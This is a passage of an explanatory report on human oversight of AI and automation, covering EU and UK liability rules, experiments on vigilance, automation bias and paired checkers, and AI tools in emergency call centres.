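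The woman's route to compensation would differ too. In Europe, she could bring a product liability claim against either developer, and her claim would be strong if the traffic-light system breached Article 14. In Britain, the taxi's insurer would have to pay her first under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes is already in force. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This seems better for her, since she wouldn't have to show which company's software failed before being paid.

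The control-room operator is the person most likely to be blamed for a failure she had little control over, and neither European nor British law gives her immunity. In Europe, she could at least cite the city's breach of Article 26 in her defence. If the taxi had been a private car with a user in charge, British law would have protected that user even if he had been reading his email.

### Does the law ask for more than presence?

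Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Htin similarly argues that the AI Act and other laws require overseers to be present without ensuring that they can oversee. On this view, a regulator that orders people to do something they can't do reliably sets them up to fail and take the blame. As an example, Htin attributes Vasquez's distraction to the boredom of monitoring a reliable system, but her phone was streaming a show before the car reached the public road.

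Htin makes an argument about negligence. American judges often use the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital could have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's score, at a cost of €6 a scan. If this prevents one missed bleed in every 10,000 scans, and each missed bleed causes a loss of €500,000, P × L is €50 a scan. Because €6 is less than €50, the hospital is negligent under the formula if it does not take the precaution.

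But an AI tool may detect patterns that no human can see. Htin argues that checking its output would then take almost unlimited effort, so B would exceed any possible loss and the formula would excuse the hospital. This is a good objection to relying on a radiologist to verify each result, but a weaker one to oversight in general, because the hospital can still compare the tool's results with what later happened to the patients, at ordinary cost.

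Article 14 of the final AI Act requires human oversight to be effective, and Article 26 requires the people who carry it out to have competence, training, authority and support. A city that assigned an untrained clerk to oversee its traffic-light system, with no power to override it, would clearly breach Article 26. The complaint that the law requires only a human's presence is therefore also unfair to the final text, which did not exist when Green wrote in 2022.

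The critics' argument about enforcement is stronger. Article 14 requires the system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. "Necessary support" presumably includes enough time, yet the Act sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of screens per person. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A manager who allows forty seconds a scan could claim to be complying, and a regulator would have little basis for testing that claim.

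*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a clear standard for effective oversight as an unsolved problem. Technical standards might eventually help, but according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the three drafts that European standards bodies had released for comment by May 2026 covered risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. The Commission has also not yet issued its guidelines on the duties of developers and deployers.

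The 2026 amendments weakened a related rule that had required all developers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Developers and deployers must now take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems still applies.

Article 26's list does not include independence. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that doctors who oversee medical AI need to be able to judge cases independently of it, which is difficult for a radiologist who always sees the AI's answer first.

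Regulators could deal with much of this by testing whether oversight works. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A hospital could give its radiologists a practice set that includes 100 scans the tool had misread, under normal working conditions. If they caught 80 of the errors with three minutes per scan but only 35 with forty seconds, the hospital would have good evidence that the shorter time was not "necessary support". Someone would still have to decide how many missed errors are too many, and people may try harder when they know they are being tested.

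Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. As *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises it, an institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, then submit it for democratic review and approval. The AI Act already does part of this by requiring developers to assess high-risk systems, or have an outside body assess them, before selling them. But this assessment concerns the product, so it can't show whether a particular hospital will have enough radiologists on a Sunday night.

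Britain avoids most of the criticism for authorised cars, because the law does not expect anyone to watch the road. But the same problem could return in the remote control room. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers create a licensing scheme for operators but leaves the requirements to later regulations, so there is no rule yet on how many vehicles one person may supervise. In the United States, Waymo, which hopes to offer rides in London, has about one agent for every 43 cars.

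Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, also object that the draft safety principles do not expressly cover data collection or monitoring. The government could still cover both elsewhere in the framework. If it does not require companies to record what a remote worker saw and how long she had to answer, investigators will struggle to tell whether a wrong answer was due to her carelessness or to a badly designed question.

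## Experiments on people who watch over automation, alone and in pairs

Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system are expected to notice when it behaves abnormally. Since the Second World War, psychologists have tested whether people can do this. They have found that one person watching a reliable machine misses a lot. Adding a second person often helps, but sometimes much less than an employer would expect.

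### One person watching

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps over a plain white background and had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. This was the first experimental demonstration of such a decline, known as the vigilance decrement.

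The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare faults, and the skills they need to take over fade while the machine does the work every day.

Lifeguards are a good test of whether experience helps people stay vigilant, since most of their job is spotting rare emergencies. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, summarise earlier experiments in which lifeguards became worse at detecting drowning the longer they watched, whatever their experience or cognitive ability. Even highly trained lifeguards' performance declined significantly within ten minutes.

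Sharpe and Tyndall go further and argue that perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone, partly because attention rises and falls several times a second. This seems right but has little practical importance, because a pool doesn't need a perfect lifeguard. The number of emergencies a lifeguard misses after ten minutes or an hour matters more, and that number can change. Sharpe and Tyndall concede that intensive training has let elite soldiers stay vigilant longer than usual.

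Peter Hancock, who studies human factors, argued in 2013 that researchers partly create the decline in attention that they measure. They put people in front of a dull display with nothing else to do, and the participants' attention fades. People who choose what they watch can often stay attentive for hours.

Some of the evidence supports him. A watcher can report fewer signals because she has become worse at telling them from the background or more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent studies in which reluctance and brief lapses of attention predicted the decrement more consistently than a loss of perception did. Some researchers attribute the reluctance to motivation and effort. Brief breaks also restore attention quickly, which would be surprising if watching used up the ability to see.

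The reply to Hancock is that many employers recreate the conditions of the laboratory. Like a participant in an experiment, a safety driver watches something she did not choose, isn't allowed to do anything else and almost never has to act. His argument is a good reason to redesign such jobs, but it doesn't make the people who do them today any more reliable.

### Relying on an automated aid

Mackworth's watchers had no machine to help them. People can become complacent when a machine usually finds the problem first, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that this affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment it describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still detected fewer than people doing the task by hand.

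In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students who flew a simplified aircraft on a computer. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

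The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges, which contradicted it, were always accurate. They even underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Warning people that a machine makes mistakes is therefore not enough to make them check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

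Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid improved overall performance, but the remaining errors were concentrated in the events where it had failed. If those events were the dangerous ones, the aid would do more harm than good.

Similar errors occur in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions cut inexperienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from about 80% to 20%.

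### Doctors and an AI that got worse

A machine that has worked well can also deteriorate, for example after a faulty update or when it is used on a different kind of patient. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

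Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It then gave the right answer for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

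The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer there meant accepting the AI's mistake. The participants did this about four times in ten. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed.

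A rough calculation shows how visible the decline should have been. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies eight in ten sounds correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with the AI whenever exactly one of them is right.

| Block of ten recordings | Correct answers from the AI | Expected disagreements with the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 2.6 |
| Second | 6 | 4.4 |
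| Third | 5 | 5.0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 8.0 |

The change from the first block to the second would be easy to miss, since two extra disagreements in ten cases could be chance. Eight in ten is much harder to miss. But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, and the participants seem to have doubted themselves as well as the AI. Among the half who classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but confidence in those answers fell.

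In the last block, participants who classified the sound before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be chance, so the safer conclusion is that classifying first, which was meant to protect participants, didn't help. Those who classified first could revise their answers, and in the last block every revision towards the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

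A real malfunction might be harder to spot than this one, because it could be subtler and the doctor would be busier. But a doctor would usually know more about a patient than a heart sound, an age group and a sex, and that might expose the AI's mistakes. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Experience made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence because the sample included so few experienced doctors.

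Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting malfunctions, because they can look for patterns across many patients. By the same arithmetic, if the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, the expected number of disagreements between the AI and the doctors' first answers would rise from 130 to 220 over 500 recordings. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, but someone has to record the doctors' first answers and count the disagreements to detect it.

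### What two checkers ought to catch

People often try to make up for the limits of one watcher by adding another. If two people each catch 80% of errors and work independently, only 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2), so together they catch 96%. This calculation assumes that each person works as hard as they would alone, and that the errors one person misses are no harder than average for the other to catch.

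| How the two work | Each catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with full effort | 80% | 96% |
| With full effort, but the second finds only half of what the first missed | 80% | 90% |
| Independently, but sharing the task reduces their effort | 65% | 88% |
| The second copies the first | 80% | 80% |

If two people work independently, reduced effort from sharing the task would have to lower each person's detection rate from 80% to about 55% before the pair did no better than one person working alone. If one copies the other, the second person adds nothing, and copying is harder to detect than reduced effort because both people still appear to catch 80% of errors.

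Adding checkers can eventually make a team less likely to catch a problem. If each extra person lowered everyone's rate by another 15 points, three people would catch about 88%, four would catch 82% and five would catch 67%, which is worse than one person alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey report in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that the political scientist Scott Sagan reached a similar conclusion about redundant staff. The constant 15-point drop is an assumption, but the risk is real if people in larger groups feel less needed.

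The result also depends on what happens when the two people disagree. The figures above assume that either person can raise the alarm. If both must agree, two independent people who each catch 80% of real threats will act on only 64% of them, but they will also raise far fewer false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, the pair will flag nearly 10% of those cases when either person can raise the alarm and 0.25% when both must agree. The EU's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match therefore protects people from false matches but causes some true ones to be missed.

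### Pairs that did no better than one person

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it with others. Psychologists first measured it in activities such as pulling a rope or clapping, and researchers have since tested for it in several experiments on people who supervise automation.

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the flight task. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch and worked through multiplication problems. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid missed. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on this measure, and they did not follow significantly fewer wrong instructions.

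The second student may still have helped a little, because an experiment of this size could miss a modest benefit. She was also at a disadvantage, because she had sums to do and had to tell the pilot about any problem she noticed. But a real co-pilot also has other work and has to speak up. In a companion study at NASA, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias persisted among professional aircrews too. That study had no group of pilots working alone, so it can't show how much the second pilot contributed.

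Counting errors alone also can't show whether people loafed, so Cymek, Jahn and Manzey counted how often people checked. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they could check each of 144 automated decisions by clicking to see the raw data behind it. They also had two other tasks. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average. People who believed that a partner was checking the same decisions checked 85, and together the two partners covered 125.

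Two people working independently, each checking 112 decisions, would together have covered about 137. Pairs covered 125, so sharing the task lost about half of the expected gain, and the remaining difference from 112 was too small to rule out chance. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they would have caught a fault.

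Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added real failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together the pairs did no better than one person. Other participants who shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people checked less and missed more failures when they shared the task without individual tracking.

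A 25% drop should not by itself cancel the benefit of a second person. If it lowered each person's detection rate from 80% to 60%, a pair whose misses were independent would still catch 84% of failures. So the partners may also have been missing the same failures, or the benefit may have been too small for the experiments to detect.

### Inspecting after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received each picture after a robot arm had supposedly inspected the board and marked the defects in red. The inspection was simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance which defects the robot would mark. It marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five.

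Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched for the same length of time and uncovered about the same area of each board. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw.

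The evidence is not especially strong, because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because neither a supervisor nor the students could have seen it happening.

The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its marks in place, the two together found about 94, compared with roughly 77, or about 80%, for students working alone. However, the students and the robot together missed 1.7 defects, when they would have missed about 0.8 if the students had paid full attention. In a life-safety job, an employer who had planned for full attention would have roughly twice as many undetected errors as expected.

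### Pairs that did better

Later experiments had more favorable results for pairs. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gave people 320 noisy images designed to resemble mammograms and asked them to find a hidden letter E. One image in ten contained the letter.

In the first experiment, partners inspected the same images without seeing each other's marks. They searched for as long as people working alone, and pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two people working independently, each finding 40%, would together find 64%, so sharing the task did not worsen these pairs' performance.

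In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The partner seemed very reliable until the marks stopped in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. Even so, pairs found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, compared with 36% for people working alone. Pairs also raised more false alarms than individuals in both experiments, though the numbers were small.

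These results conflict with the chemical-plant studies less than they seem to. In the plant, participants had other tasks that needed attention, and a reliable machine had already made each decision, so a second human was a third check. In the image search, participants had no other task, and one person missed so many targets that a second look was clearly worthwhile. Cymek suspects that workload explains part of the difference. She also describes two earlier experiments on quality control in a simulated chemical plant, where second checkers who could see a reliable partner's results cut their effort substantially, while those who could not see them did not.

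A manager should therefore expect the least from a second person who is busy, can see the first answer and rarely finds anything to correct. Most of these participants were students working with strangers for an hour or two, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a control room.

A second person can do more than check. *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, by the pilots' union ALPA, describes a NASA experiment in which 36 pilots flew seven scenarios in a Boeing 737 simulator. In the six scenarios where something went wrong, pilots flying alone had a much higher workload, which was associated with more errors. The union has an interest in keeping two pilots, but it is plausible that a colleague is most valuable once an emergency has begun. Experiments that only count missed faults would not measure this benefit. Uber also gave it up when it changed from two operators per car to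 one.

### What employers can do

The simplest precaution is to keep watches short. Strong evidence shows that attention declines early, but no single limit suits every job. Mackworth's watchers lost the most attention in the first half-hour, and lifeguards' attention had declined within ten minutes. Sharpe and Tyndall cite work suggesting that people controlling an industrial process can stay attentive for up to 45 minutes. After the Tempe crash, Uber allowed two hours between compulsory breaks, which looks long by comparison, though a moving car gives people more to look at than a clock hand does.

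Rotation also adds risk, because each new lifeguard has to learn which swimmers were struggling. A pool that changes its lifeguard every ten minutes has six handovers an hour. Having the two lifeguards overlap for a minute would reduce the risk, provided both know which of them is on watch during that minute.

Employers can also insert test cases, since people miss rare targets partly because they are rare. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds fake weapons to some X-ray images of real bags. The fake weapons give screeners something to find and should counter the reluctance to report that seems to develop during a long watch. Cymek cites the method as an existing way to improve detection but did not test it.

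In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes inserting known errors into the work of people who review AI, much like testing radiologists with scans their tool had misread. Neely is a consultant giving an opinion, but the proposal seems sound. An employer needs about 60 inserted errors to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within ten points either way, so it would learn little about any one reviewer from a handful a year.

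The inserted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches crude fakes may still accept a plausible mistake, and an AI may make errors nobody thought to insert. Live tests need a safe way to end. In Baltimore County, for example, a fake gun alert would have to disappear before a principal or police officer could act on it.

Blind checks, where the second person doesn't see the first answer, are the best protection against copying. In Cymek's image search, pairs found about the same share of targets whether or not the second person saw the first answer, so hiding it seems to matter less when inspection is the only task. Hiding it probably matters more when the first checker is very reliable and the second is busy, as is usual when a person checks an AI.

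In the heart-sound experiment, a single person gave a blind answer and could then abandon it, so the result does not necessarily count against blind checks. A hospital could instead keep the doctor's first answer and send every disagreement with the AI to a colleague who has seen neither answer. If the AI is 90% accurate and the doctor is 80% accurate, about a quarter of cases would need a second opinion. That may be too many for routine work, but a hospital could do it for a random sample of cases, which would also give it the figures it needs to notice a malfunction.

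Making each person's work visible also seems to help. In the 2018 experiments, expecting individual feedback was enough to prevent social loafing. The evidence from working pilots is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots in a simulator made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

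The two results may differ because people normally can't see how much each student contributed to a team result, whereas pilots already expect others to judge their flying. If so, accountability would help most where nobody can currently tell who checked what. It should involve regular feedback on checking, because someone who is only blamed after an accident doesn't learn beforehand what she is missing.

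Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots sometimes remembered seeing warning signs that had not been there. An operator's honest account of what she checked may therefore be wrong, which is another reason to keep records.

Cameras and other sensors could detect fading attention directly. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tracked the eyes of 12 people who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. They reacted more slowly the longer they had waited for something to do. Their eye movements differed depending on whether they had been idle for a while or working for a long time, and could predict slow reactions better than chance. This is promising, but predicting better than chance is a low standard for an alarm that would interrupt someone at work.

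*Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviews 34 studies of such methods and concludes that laboratory findings are a long way from tools that a control room could use. Most of the studies had between 10 and 30 participants. Current systems also can't reliably distinguish a controller who has too little to do from one who has too much, which is a serious weakness because the two need opposite changes in workload.

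A simpler sensor can still detect an operator looking at a phone, as the cameras Uber installed after the crash were designed to do. It would not have detected a problem with the students who checked circuit boards after the robot had inspected them, because they kept looking in the right places.

Finally, employers can rehearse the moment when the automation fails. Bainbridge recommended giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. The main argument for such drills is that unused skills fade. Skitka's results suggest that instruction alone is a poor substitute. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each message significantly reduced their errors. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out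 of six, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

A realistic drill would come without warning, late in a quiet watch. An operator who has just started a shift and expects a test will probably react faster than one who has had nothing to do for an hour, so an announced drill at the start of a shift would overstate how quickly operators could take over.

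## AI in emergency call centres

An emergency call-taker has to work out what is wrong by listening to a stranger who may be panicking. Software can now listen to the same call and advise the call-taker, and in some American centres it answers callers by itself. The evidence for using AI as an adviser is much better than the evidence for letting it answer calls alone, but even as an adviser it has helped less than people would expect from its accuracy.

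### The Copenhagen trial

From September 2018 to December 2019, Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested software that analysed calls for signs of cardiac arrest. When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher who recognises it quickly can talk the caller through CPR before the ambulance arrives. Every second, the software estimated the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software could display a prominent alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

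*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned calls that triggered an alert to two groups. In one group the dispatcher saw the alert, and in the other the system recorded it but kept it hidden. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board. The researchers used a national register to confirm which patients had had an arrest. There were 318 confirmed arrests among the calls with a visible alert and 336 among those with a hidden one.

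| Outcome | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet across all 169,049 calls that the software processed, it identified 85.0% of arrests and dispatchers only 77.5%. (Dispatchers did better in the trial itself because it included only arrests that the software had flagged, which were presumably easier for people to recognise too.)

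The trial leaves open the possibility that alerts help. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of cardiac arrests, so the gain could have been at most 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points.

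### Why a better detector did not make a better team

An alert improves recognition only if it changes the mind of a dispatcher who would otherwise have missed the cardiac arrest. Dispatchers missed 9.5% of arrests without alerts and 6.9% with them. Taken at face value, this difference means that alerts led dispatchers to recognise about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed. In 22 calls, the software correctly warned of an arrest that the dispatcher never recognised.

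This is under-reliance, which means ignoring or rejecting a machine's output when it is right. It is the opposite of automation bias, and the remedies for one can worsen the other.

More than four in five alerts were false, mainly because real cases were so rare, as with the gun alerts in Baltimore County. Dispatchers therefore had good reason to doubt the alerts, and those who disagreed with one were usually right. If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more full cardiac-arrest responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest.

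Those 1,519 responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, which seems worthwhile to recognise 54 more arrests if enough ambulances are free. A manager can see this total, but a dispatcher handling one call at a time can't. The service's management should therefore decide whether dispatchers act on doubtful alerts, and can then train them accordingly. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have given dispatchers more training.

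The software also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. A dispatcher could not tell whether it had detected something she had missed or had transcribed the caller's words incorrectly.

An alert can also arrive too late to matter, but this was probably not the main problem in Copenhagen, where alerts appeared on average about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. Seeing the alert still saved almost no time, because when it was hidden, dispatchers recognised the arrest about 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Dispatchers who saw the alert may already have been asking the questions that would confirm an arrest, and carried on.

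### What researchers have tested since

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 relevant studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, one of them in Copenhagen. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of these checked it on independent data from elsewhere. Three used simulated calls or scenarios. None of the 18 tested an AI that handled real emergency calls alone.

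The second trial had a slightly better result. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied two Swedish centres at times when more low-priority patients were waiting than there were ambulances. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, and in a random half of cases the tool marked the patient with the highest estimated risk. The sickest patient, judged by vital signs recorded afterwards, got the first ambulance in 68.3% of cases with the tool and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have given 55.7%.

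This is weak evidence of a benefit. The trial ended before reaching its planned size, and the researchers warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make the result non-significant. The trial also excluded the most urgent patients.

Swedish dispatchers also relied on the tool too little, though this was a smaller problem than in Copenhagen. They followed it 80.9% of the time, and Spangler and colleagues estimate that following it every time would have raised the success rate to 72.2%. The dispatchers may have been more willing to follow its advice because they had asked for it and had to choose somebody anyway. Showing them how confident the tool was made almost no difference to whether they followed it, even though its confident choices were right more often.

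According to the review by Lee and colleagues, a later analysis of the Copenhagen system linked the cardiac arrests it missed to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers. These also mislead dispatchers, so they and the software may often miss the same patients.

### What American centres let AI do

*Survey* (Carey, December 2026) reported on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals, which found that 42% of US emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes both centres that were only considering a product and centres where AI answers the phone. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

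The sheriff's office in San Diego County, California, put an AI system called Hyper on its non-emergency line in March 2026. Dispatchers still answer every call to 911, the US emergency number. Hyper asks callers what they need, then answers their question, texts them a link or transfers them to the right office. Police1 reports that Hyper sends apparent emergencies, such as a crime in progress, to the emergency line. Callers wait in a queue for a dispatcher if Hyper does not understand them or they ask for a person.

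The office tested Hyper for six months. Staff gave it tens of thousands of recorded calls and tried to confuse it, then let it answer calls from the public for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours. They left it on permanently only after it had performed well during the 12 busiest hours of the day.

*Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that Hyper had diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from dispatchers about a week after the launch. On one Tuesday, callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, down from 211 on the same day a year earlier. Comparing two days proves little, though the centre's commander later told Police1 that waits had halved. None of these figures measures how many emergencies Hyper failed to recognise.

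New Orleans also uses AI on the 911 line, but for a much narrower task. The tool, made by Carbyne, can answer only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that has already been reported. It asks whether the call is about that crash. According to TheBlaze's *New Orleans 911 shoots down report that it is replacing humans* (2026), the city's 911 agency says any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. The tool tells callers who say "yes" that the agency knows about the crash and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information.

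This rule handles some worrying cases well. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) quotes a commenter responding to a newspaper's false suggestion that AI was replacing the city's call-takers. The commenter asked what would happen to someone who had to be discreet and pretend to order a pizza. That caller would go back to the queue because she has not said yes. A harder case is a bystander who says yes and hangs up without realising that the driver's worsening condition counts as new information.

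The agency says the AI handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash. It audited every such call during the trial phase and reported that "100 percent were processed properly", but it did not specify how it defined "processed properly", according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*.

In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI assistant nicknamed Lezle answers non-emergency calls. Early on, it told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online, even though the county sends an officer to every crash, according to K8 News, cited in Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*.

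*Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI from the Danish company Corti has listened to all of the city's medical 911 calls since December 2023, without public disclosure. The AI sometimes prompts dispatchers to send a caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. The danger is automation bias, since a dispatcher who accepts a wrong prompt could delay treatment. Under-reliance would be fairly safe, because a caller whose dispatcher ignored the prompt would get an ambulance.

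| Place | What the AI may decide | When a person takes the call | What happens about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego County | Where to send a non-emergency caller, or what to tell them | Apparent emergency, unclear call, or caller's request | Staff monitor calls, and the company updates the software |
| New Orleans | Whether a caller is reporting a known crash | Any answer except "yes", or caller stays on the line | The agency audited all AI-handled calls in the trial phase |
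| Craighead County | Where to send a non-emergency caller, or what to tell them | Words such as "breathing" or "fire", among other cases | Dispatchers tell administrators, who fix the error or refer it to the programmer |
| Seattle | Nothing alone, but it prompts the dispatcher | Always | Officials could not explain how they measured success |

### Who answers for a misrouted emergency

The last column of the table mostly shows who repairs the software. The press accounts don't identify anyone who would be accountable to a caller whose emergency was sent to the wrong place. Academics at Tulane University told IBTimes UK that no city or national policy specifically governs AI in emergency response. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will classify systems that rank emergency calls as high-risk.

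The agency seems to bear most of the responsibility when the AI acts alone, because the agency decides which calls the AI may keep and what happens when the AI is unsure. The developer should answer for faults it knew about or failed to test for. A dispatcher who never received the call can't reasonably be blamed for how it was handled.

In Craighead County, the AI apparently lacked a rule that every dispatcher knew. Involving dispatchers in the design could prevent such mistakes. In Sparks, Nevada, dispatchers helped write the rules for transferring calls and spent four months testing them with the developer, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*.

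Responsibility is less clear in Seattle. A city councillor said that "humans must be in the loop" (KIRO 7, *‘Humans must be in the loop’*, 2026), but a human dispatcher already takes every call. If she follows a bad prompt from the AI, she could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the failure of a tool whose accuracy the fire department has not explained. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* reports that a city technology officer warned the department years ago that experimenting with AI on medical calls posed equity risks.

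### Vacancies, waiting times and lost practice

Staff shortages give emergency call centres a strong reason to want help from AI. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites a survey of 1,379 call-centre staff in which 74% reported open positions. In San Diego County, 17 of 115 dispatcher posts were vacant. In many centres the same people answer the emergency and non-emergency lines, so a question about a parking ticket can occupy someone who is needed for a fire. AI can also help callers who don't speak English, and the system in Sparks handles more than 30 languages.

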